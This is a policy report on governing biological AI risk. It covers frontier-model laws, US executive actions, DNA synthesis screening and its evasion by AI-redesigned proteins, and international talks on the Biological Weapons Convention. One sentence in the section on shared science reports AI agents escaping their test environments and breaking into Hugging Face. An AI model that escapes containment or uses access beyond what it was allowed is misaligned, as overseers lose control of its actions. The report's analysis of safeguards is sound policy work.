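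For now, the big AI companies have some influence over tools they didn't build, because a beginner who depends on Claude or GPT to operate a biological program has to get past that company's filters, even if the program itself has none. The companies could extend their safeguards to the riskiest open tools, which would cost university developers nothing. But an expert can run the tools without an agent, and a beginner will be able to avoid the filters once an open-weight model can operate them well enough.

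## What have governments made compulsory?

Governments have imposed fairly few requirements, and most apply to developers of the largest general-purpose models. The European Union and California already require these companies to plan for catastrophic risks, including biological ones, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws covers a typical biological AI tool. By October 2027, scientists with US federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Other US measures, such as early government access to new models and the White House Accord, are voluntary.

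### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules for these models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add models below that line. The developer must then:

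- evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them
- protect the model against theft and tampering

These duties began in August 2025. The Act gives little detail on how to fulfil them, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

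Signatories agree to examine every model with systemic risk for four dangers, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and go ahead only if the model stays within that limit. This is close to the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped, except that a regulator now oversees it. But each company proposes its own limit, and a generous one is easy to meet. Companies send their safety frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, and may publish only a summary.

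The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

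These are the strongest powers any government has over frontier models. But they are only four months old, and the AI Office can use them only if it notices a problem. GovAI's complaint that the Office can see little of how companies respond to worrying findings is therefore serious.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the results of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one of the causes.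 It also protects employees who report such risks.

California's SB 53 makes large developers' voluntary frameworks legally binding, and the state's attorney general can sue a developer that ignores its own. But the state doesn't decide what a framework should require, and a company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore reword its upper biological threshold in May 2026 without breaking this law.

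New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. New York's law will still be stricter in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

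| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Can the government order changes to a risky model? | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

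A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million in Europe but only $1 million for a violation in California. The bad publicity would probably cost it more than the California fine.

Congress could replace both state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated in June, would "federalize" state laws on developing AI models. In return, it would go further than either state by having licensed outside organisations audit frontier developers and judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a basis in law and require it to examine safeguards against biological threats.

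The draft's definition of catastrophic risk is weak on biology. It counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". Much of the help that worries researchers involves finding, explaining and correcting public information, and a company could argue that the definition excludes it. The draft also treats a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, so auditors would have to weigh drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic.

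### Why these laws miss biological AI tools

All three laws use computing power to decide which models deserve attention. Biological AI tools need much less of it. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times its number of parameters (the values it adjusts during training) times the number of pieces of data it reads. The genome model Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and read about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

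6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

This is less than a quarter of the EU threshold and about 2% of California's. A much larger successor would probably be exempt too, because the laws apply only to models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language, images or video as a sign of that range. The EU Act also exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research, and most university laboratories fall far below California's revenue threshold.

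Some general-purpose models also fall below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the same estimate, and its successor V3.1, which was built on it, was among the most permissive models on BioTIER. The Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but its developer is not automatically required to assess biological risks as part of that category.

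The United States briefly had a separate reporting threshold for biological AI models. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training took more than 10²³ operations. Evo 2's training took about 22 times that many. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out. The order required only reporting, so it would not have protected the model, but officials would have known which models to examine.

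In its August 2026 study, the Belfer Center recommends federal rules for models and automated laboratories that exceed thresholds for both computing power and biological capability. A capability threshold would be more useful than a computing threshold but harder to write into law, because regulators would need an accepted test and someone to run it on more than a thousand tools.

### Early access and a secret framework

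On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order encouraging frontier developers to give the US government access to new models 30 days before release. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), an earlier version would have set the period at 90 days. The White House postponed the signing after companies complained about overregulation. The final order explicitly rules out requiring a licence or advance approval.

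The order gave agencies 60 days to design classified tests for identifying "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence, then decides which models qualify. The order is mostly about hacking, and the public can't tell how much weight the tests give to biology, if any. That matters because a model can be much better at hacking than at biology, or the reverse.

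On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking the administration to publish the framework it had developed under the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed first, and the other signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress. The signatories accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. But they argued that the public should know the standards and procedures, that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needed to see it before writing a law.

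Officials have good reasons to keep biological test questions secret, but they could still publish which dangers they test for, who makes the decision and what happens when a model does badly. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether 30 days of access is an effective check.

CAISI had agreements with several companies before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, when the centre had a different name. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported. The agreements give the government time to examine a model before release, which it couldn't get from published reports. But they rely on the companies' cooperation, and a bad result doesn't automatically delay the release.

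### The Fable 5 restriction

The government soon showed that it could stop a release without a licensing system. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was good at finding security flaws. The White House asked the company not to release it more widely, according to Teran. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the order ruling out advance approval.

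The Commerce Department, worried that people could get around the model's safeguards against hacking, then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals. US export controls can treat sharing sensitive technology with a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic probably withdrew Fable 5 everywhere because it couldn't check the nationalities of millions of users in that time. Public access returned after the department relented.

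This was the most forceful government action against a frontier model in 2026, and it came from a country with no federal law on such models. SecureBio contrasts it with the cautious release of Mythos Preview, which gave defenders time to fix weaknesses but worked only because one company chose to act responsibly. Neither case involved an established way to decide when a model was too dangerous or what would make it safe enough to return.

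If officials had good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were failing, waiting for a formal hearing could have been reckless. But they raised their concerns in informal talks, so outsiders can't check the evidence or learn from the decision, and other developers didn't find out what standard they would have to meet. The European Commission can also have a model withdrawn, but the company normally has a chance to respond first and can challenge the decision in court.

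A similar emergency in biology would be harder to handle, since confirming that a design works may take months in a laboratory. SecureBio wants a national standard that keeps advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default, so that officials don't have to devise a restriction in a hurry. Virginia has asked a state commission to study a less strict option, in which expert bodies would check models that companies submit voluntarily and award a seal of approval. Neither proposal establishes who would have the authority to declare that a model had become too dangerous.

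### What synthesis screening checks

The most developed compulsory measure regulates DNA synthesis rather than AI. Most laboratories order long pieces of DNA from specialist companies, which build them from a sequence the laboratory sends. Anyone who wants to physically make an AI-designed genome therefore usually needs a supplier or a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory.

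Synthesis screening checks both the ordered sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of known organisms and flags it if it resembles part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Under the older US rules, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *FAQs*, the software looked for the "best match" and flagged a sequence if its closest known relative was a federally regulated organism or toxin. The supplier also checks that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a legitimate reason to order. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a flagged sequence, so a member of staff reviews each one, asks the customer questions and decides whether to make it.

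Many leading suppliers already screen voluntarily, but screening costs money and delays orders, and a competitor that skips it can charge less. For this reason, parts of the industry have taken the unusual step of asking for regulation.

### Sixteen years from guidance to a rule

The US government published its first screening guidance in 2010 as a voluntary best practice. Industry turned the guidance into standards and updated them in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), and the government revised its own guidance in 2023. The White House released a stricter framework in April 2024. It required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The framework relied largely on suppliers to attest to their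 own compliance.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a new version. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House science office to note the delay and ask whether a replacement existed. The same month, scientists, technologists and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for compulsory screening. Over this period, frontier models got much better at biology while the status of the main US check on physical DNA remained unresolved.

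The replacement finally came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stronger system, as the table shows.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Researchers with federal life-sciences funding | Researchers with federal life-sciences funding |
| Who checks that screening works | Mostly the suppliers themselves | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
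| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules for their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited offline exceptions |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers should report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and suppliers report unresolved concerns |

NIST will write the screening standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and send testers to check the screeners. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, and suppliers must keep their records for at least eight years. The policy applies to orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

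A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. One person's violation can count against the whole institution, which is probably enough to make universities pay close attention. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its law against fraud by contractors and grantees.

The policy's coverage is much weaker. It doesn't bind private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals, and a supplier with no federally funded customers can ignore it. NTI notes that the policy encourages applying the rules to all orders but has no mechanism to make that happen. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to have federal funding, so much of the benefit depends on suppliers choosing to screen every customer. Many may find that easier than running two systems.

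Biologists welcomed the policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a story in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found important terms still vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins for older machines but doesn't require them to.

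Funding is another problem, because NIST has to do a great deal of technical work quickly and the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST can't verify enough screeners in time, officials will have to postpone the rules or prevent scientists from buying ordinary DNA. The policy phases in over 340 days and takes full effect around 11 October 2027, a few weeks after NTI's 18-month period ends. A later president could also rewrite the policy.

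The administration has tightened other rules for grantees. In July 2026 it published a policy on high-risk life-sciences research. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said the policy holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such work (Nextgov/FCW, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

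### Two bills in Congress

Only Congress can readily extend screening to the whole American market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S.3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, on 29 January 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). Some accounts date it to 4 February, when the senators announced it (Office of Senator Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026). The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026).

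The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and is still pending. A House bill with a similar purpose, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The measure has progressed slowly, though it faces no obvious partisan opposition. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes its momentum to national security concerns in both parties, support from industry and recent biosecurity incidents. The obstacles she lists are congressional gridlock and the danger that companies could shape the rules to suit themselves. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes a conservative case for the law, arguing that it would codify what responsible companies already do and shut careless suppliers out of the world's largest market for synthetic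 DNA.

That market could also give an American law influence abroad. A foreign supplier that wanted American customers would have to screen their orders, and might decide to screen everyone's. The law could spread screening much faster than a treaty, though it wouldn't affect a supplier that didn't want to sell to the United States.

### Dangerous sequences that match nothing on the list

Matching an order against known sequences works well when the danger comes from a known organism. But two proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job, and AI design tools are good at finding such alternatives. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past the screening software then in use.

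The team had treated the problem as software engineers treat a security flaw. Before publishing, it privately told governments and suppliers about the problem, then worked with screening companies on improvements. The updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that the team considered most likely to work. The team worked only on computers and didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. It also entrusted the sensitive data to an independent biosecurity organisation, which shares it only with approved researchers.

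The repair is encouraging because it was fast and most of the companies involved adopted it without being legally required to. But it addressed one generation of design tools, and screening will need more repairs for later ones. NIST's power to update its standards and keep testing screeners may therefore be the most valuable part of the November policy.

Teran reports that some analysts think S.3741 relies too heavily on similarity to known sequences, because AI tools can produce working designs that resemble nothing on a watchlist. The Belfer Center wants compulsory screening based on what a sequence would do rather than what it resembles.

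Function is the right thing to worry about, but today's predictions of it are weak, and a screener that relied on them would miss some threats and flag a lot of ordinary research. It makes sense for now to use both methods and write the law so that regulators can change the balance as predictions improve. NTI recommends something similar, with NIST testing screeners against AI-designed sequences and the Commerce Department reviewing its rules every two years.

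Another approach is to label designs when AI tools generate them. Google DeepMind has developed SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without damaging their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* explains that a supplier could then recognise the design as AI-generated. The watermark would help only with tools whose developers adopt it, so a design without one could still be AI-generated.

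Customer checks don't depend on recognising the sequence, so they become more important as AI improves. They are limited, though, because some of the people who could do the most harm work at respectable institutions.

The people who fund screening no longer regard it as sufficient. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post for Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) repeat the organisation's targets that, by 2030, more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. But they say many current screening methods need further updates because of recent technical advances, including more capable AI agents. They are extending their work to automated laboratories and contract research companies, and would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective. As far as they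 can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

### European and British plans

The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Suppliers of synthetic DNA and benchtop machines would have to check for dangerous sequences, make sure customers have a legitimate need and report suspicious orders. The proposal covers both privately and publicly funded customers, so it is broader than the American policy. It can't become law until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, and they would then have to give suppliers time to prepare.

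The British government issued guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen sequences and customers, but following it is voluntary. Hopkins also mentions an initiative in New Zealand and recommends that governments use common international standards. Otherwise, a supplier selling in several countries might have to check the same order against different lists, and a customer could look for the country with the weakest list.

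### What the November elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

The result probably matters more for rules on AI models than for DNA screening. Screening already had sponsors in both parties, and the administration has just required it of its own grantees, so a veto would be hard to explain. Rules for frontier developers divide politicians more. Democrats will have more say over whether a federal law replaces SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and what companies must accept in exchange. President Trump's order of June 2026 ruled out licensing, which suggests he would resist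 any bill that required government approval before a model's release.

S.3741 and H.R. 10197 will also lapse if they haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January, and new versions would have to be introduced. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them into one bill, Congress to pass it early in the new term, and the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year of enactment. Even if President Trump signed such a bill in February 2027, the department would have until February 2028 to issue the rules, five months after the end of the 18-month period.

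## What has international coordination achieved?

International coordination has given governments a better shared understanding of biological AI and many recommendations, but no new binding limits. The one binding global ban on biological weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, took effect in 1975. It covers weapons made with AI's help, but it has no system for checking that states obey it and no rules for AI developers.

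Governments can coordinate by agreeing on what the danger is, by adopting the same standards for testing or controlling it, or by accepting binding limits. The table shows what the main channels had achieved by early December 2026.

| Channel | Shared understanding | Shared standards | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | States agree that the weapons are unacceptable but have no joint scientific body | Yearly reports that many states don't submit | A ban on the weapons, without verification |
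| UN Security Council session of September 2026 | Governments discussed the risks but disagreed about how to respond | Proposed, not agreed | None |
| Network of government AI institutes | Yes, among its members | Some joint testing methods, mostly outside biology | None |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yes, this is its purpose | None | None |
| AIxBio Global Forum and unofficial dialogues | Yes, among specialists | Recommendations only | None |
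| US–China government talks | Talks on AI risks in general | None on biology | None on biology |

### What the convention already bans

Nearly 190 states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) says the convention also bans their use. The convention's text doesn't ban use separately, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already done so, but the members have since agreed that the convention rules it out.

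Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention defines the forbidden items by their purpose instead of listing them. It covers any biological agent or toxin, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A weapon designed with AI is therefore as illegal as one taken from nature. Member states hold a review conference about every five years, and successive conferences have confirmed that Article I applies to new science.

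Each member of the Biological Weapons Convention must also prohibit biological weapons on its own territory, including for individuals. Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every country to outlaw them for terrorists and other private groups. Some countries have done this much more thoroughly than others.

These rules don't cover AI models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon isn't a biological agent, and it usually has peaceful uses too. No provision requires its developer to test it, limit who can use it or keep its weights private. A government could interpret its duty to prevent biological weapons as including such measures, but the members haven't agreed that the duty requires them.

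### Why there is no verification

The convention's drafters left out inspections, partly because ordinary equipment can also serve a weapons programme. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), a Center for European Policy Analysis article, reports that earlier control efforts even considered restricting breweries. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its proposal for an inquiry.

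The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then, facing no inspections, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In the 1990s the members started negotiating a protocol that would require states to declare relevant sites and accept visits. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and could expose defence research and commercial secrets.

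President Trump reopened the subject in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. That December, Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025) suggested in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI could search genetic data for signs of unusual engineering. Such a system might help inspectors decide where to look. It would be much worse at establishing why a laboratory had altered an organism, and under Article I the legality of the work depends on its purpose. A government that distrusted the United States would also have little reason to accept an accusation based on American software.

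The offer hasn't changed the convention so far. Richard Guthrie has followed the convention for two decades, and his day-by-day account of the August negotiations, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), doesn't mention the offer. On verification, he records the American delegation raising questions about the words "legally-binding". On 7 December 2026, more than 14 months after Trump's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres still listed the lack of any way to verify compliance among the convention's gaps.

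### The working group's last week

The 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its seven topics include science, transparency and verification. It also has to design two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to organise international cooperation, such as helping poorer members with peaceful biology. By the end of August, the group had used 55 of the 60 days it was given for substantive talks. Its tenth and last session is under way in Geneva from 7 to 11 December.

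The convention's support office calculated in August that delegations had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, but delegations can still withdraw their informal agreement. On the first day of the August session, they declined to confirm several paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks, and the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, sent everybody home early to "think about if they want to be serious". Even formally agreed paragraphs don't bind anyone if the report as a whole fails.

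The unsettled text also contains some very old arguments:

- Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological materials and equipment. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse.
- The United States objected to letting bodies that aren't members of the convention, such as the EU, help pay for the cooperation work. The Netherlands replied that it probably wouldn't contribute by itself if the EU couldn't.
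- Delegations disagree about whether the new bodies should need everyone's consent to act, and about how much the annual meeting of members should decide.

For AI, the most useful part of the draft is the scientific body. Delegations have agreed that its experts will serve as individuals, not government representatives, that members will get a report every year, and that temporary groups can study particular subjects. Meyer opened the August session by pointing to viruses that scientists had designed with AI, and warned that governments might not understand such capabilities well enough to prevent misuse. Yearly reports would lag behind new models by months but would be far quicker than a review every five years. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that new bodies will matter only if states give them money, expertise and political support. Funding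 is still uncertain. In February the group agreed to give the support office a bigger role but left the number of new staff blank (CBW Events, 2026).

The draft is much less ambitious about verification. It would create another working group to discuss the subject, so even complete success in December would produce more talks rather than a verification system.

The argument over the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines shows how hard it is to agree on even a voluntary standard. Tianjin University in China helped develop the guidelines, which are principles for scientists' codes of conduct, and an international association of science academies has endorsed them. In August the United States proposed deleting the sentence that refers to them, although nobody was proposing to make them compulsory. China said that earlier drafts had used the word "endorse" and that it could accept nothing weaker than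 "acknowledge".

The group works by consensus, so a single state can block the report. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. In August the United States alone held out on how to reflect geography in choosing experts, and it alone spoke against outside donors. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events reports that some delegates already wonder whether a different forum would work better, and Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol.

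The next review conference will take place in 2027, and the members are due to choose its dates at a meeting on 14–16 December. If it falls in November and December, as the last one did in 2022, it will open after NTI's 18-month period has ended. Meyer wants some of the group's decisions to take effect at the 2027 conference because the one after it isn't expected until 2032.

### The Security Council session

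France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and used it to convene the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI was a matter of international security because it was making dual-use expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking easier to get. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that week's General Assembly debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

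The company leaders who spoke on 23 September asked governments for more than some were willing to give. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested starting with narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei also asked for systems to let states assess what frontier models can do, and for common testing standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for shared standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels for warnings about new threats.

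Amodei's proposed ban would require nothing new of Anthropic, since developing a biological weapon is already illegal. Common testing standards would be a bigger concession, because a model could fail the tests even if the company had judged it safe to release. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei also told the Council that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make sure each release was safe. Anthropic's written policy no longer goes that far, because in February the company removed its pledge to pause.

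Britain was the most receptive government. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said it would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and seek a single set of global standards (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any new global governance structure. The day before, President Trump had said the United States would refuse efforts to control AI (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026).

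China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that all countries should be free to choose their own AI technology and urged them to promote open-source models. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. These positions are compatible in general but conflict over biology, because capable open-weight models are the hardest kind to control.

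The session was a briefing, so ministers stated positions and did not negotiate a text. Britain may make more progress in the G20, but that group includes the United States and China and also works by consensus. An agreement on how to test models looks more likely there than a new institution, because Kratsios objected to global governance structures, not to measurement.

### Joint testing and shared science

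Governments have made more progress working together on measurement. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of government AI institutes. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. By mid-2025 the network had run three joint exercises, in which institutes ran the same tests on the same models and compared methods. The exercises covered how models perform in different languages and whether agents leak private information, assist with fraud or can be used for hacking, but none covered biology.

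Outside those exercises, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and published joint reports that covered biological capabilities. This shows that two governments can run such tests together and agree on what to publish. Doing the same with ten members would be harder, because biological test questions can themselves be sensitive and some governments share secrets less readily than these two. Joint testing also doesn't commit anyone to act on a bad result.

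The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has wider backing. It grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, and its advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The 2026 edition, which has 220 pages and 1,451 references, came out on 3 February, timed to inform a summit in India two weeks later. A diplomat from a country with no AI institute can therefore start from the same evidence as an American official. But the report doesn't recommend specific policies, and because it is yearly, it can quickly become outdated. The 2026 edition came out two months before the April models that changed the situation in biology.

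The UN's new scientific panel on AI can publish faster. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio also chairs the safety report. In September the panel published a brief on a July incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the software platform Hugging Face. An equally quick brief on a biological capability would be valuable, though it would have to leave out much of the evidence.

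### Where Chinese and American specialists agree

Unofficial contacts have produced the most detailed agreement on biological AI. NTI's AIxBio Global Forum brings together specialists from different countries. NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have also issued a joint statement on biosecurity and AI. It sets out "shared priorities", but neither organisation can commit its government to them.

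A longer list came from a dialogue run by INHR, a Geneva-based non-profit, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. The dialogue is mainly about military AI and includes retired generals, diplomats and technical experts from the United States, China, Russia, India and elsewhere. In May 2024 it formed a group on biology, which met in places including Thailand, Geneva and Shanghai. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) lists 20 measures, endorsed by 14 organisations including Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, St Petersburg State University, the United Services Institution of India and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

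Several of the measures are more specific than anything governments have agreed on:

- Governments should require safety tests for the most serious biological dangers and decide what happens when a model shows a worrying ability.
- They should screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, check customers, and cover benchtop machines as well as suppliers.
- Each country should name an official technical contact for other governments on biological AI.
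- The Biological Weapons Convention should get a scientific body that can advise on AI.
- Governments should consider limiting access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.

The last of these recommendations is striking because China's ambassador promoted open models at the Security Council nine months later. The recommendation is only that governments "consider" limits, so the Chinese endorsers weren't contradicting official policy outright. But they were willing to discuss in public an idea that their government's diplomats avoid. The list also includes a sensible warning to testers not to confirm a danger in the laboratory if doing so would mean creating something dangerous.

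Groups like this can work out wording that officials later borrow. The proposal for a scientific body matches the one in the Geneva draft, but states had been discussing that since at least 2022, so the dialogue can't be credited with the idea. The format also has limits. INHR states that the recommendations don't necessarily reflect every participant's views, and CNAS, which co-hosted the dialogue and helped with the drafting, has a policy of not endorsing documents.

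### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026 produced an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) lists the results that the two governments announced, which also cover trade and military communications but not biology.

The channel could still be useful. Suppose an American company found that someone in China was using its model to plan a biological attack. The US government would want a quick way to warn Beijing, and would want Beijing to warn it if the situation were reversed. It isn't clear whether such a plot would count as an AI incident. Officials would also have to decide how much to reveal about how they found out.

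Specialists disagree about whether biology is a good subject for US–China talks. Heslop and Keep argued in *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue* that it was the right place to begin, because neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons. CNAS (2026) considered military AI more promising and said that mutual distrust over COVID-19 complicated any discussion of AI misuse. Both arguments are sound. The common interest is strong, but a conversation about dangerous pathogens could easily turn into one about where COVID-19 began.

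### Is a treaty on AI and biological weapons unrealistic?

In an article published on 31 August, Lewis argued that a treaty would need the major powers to see the same threat and agree that they had to act. Negotiations would also have to involve only a few countries, which rules out starting at the UN. The Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a shared fear of nuclear war, and Lewis sees no equivalent for AI. China and Russia appear unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and China might join talks mainly to slow American progress.

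Part of this is now out of date, because less than a month later China agreed to the incident channel and the November dialogue. The United States gave the clearest refusal at the Security Council, so Lewis may be right about the prospects for a treaty but only partly right about who is blocking one.

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't fit the theory very well either. No biological crisis led to it. The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military value, and a treaty followed within three years. Lewis also considers such weapons unpredictable and hard to use, which is a reason to expect agreement, since states give up little by banning a weapon they don't want. The convention does support Lewis on the number of negotiators, because the Americans and Soviets settled most of the text between themselves before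 nearly everyone else joined.

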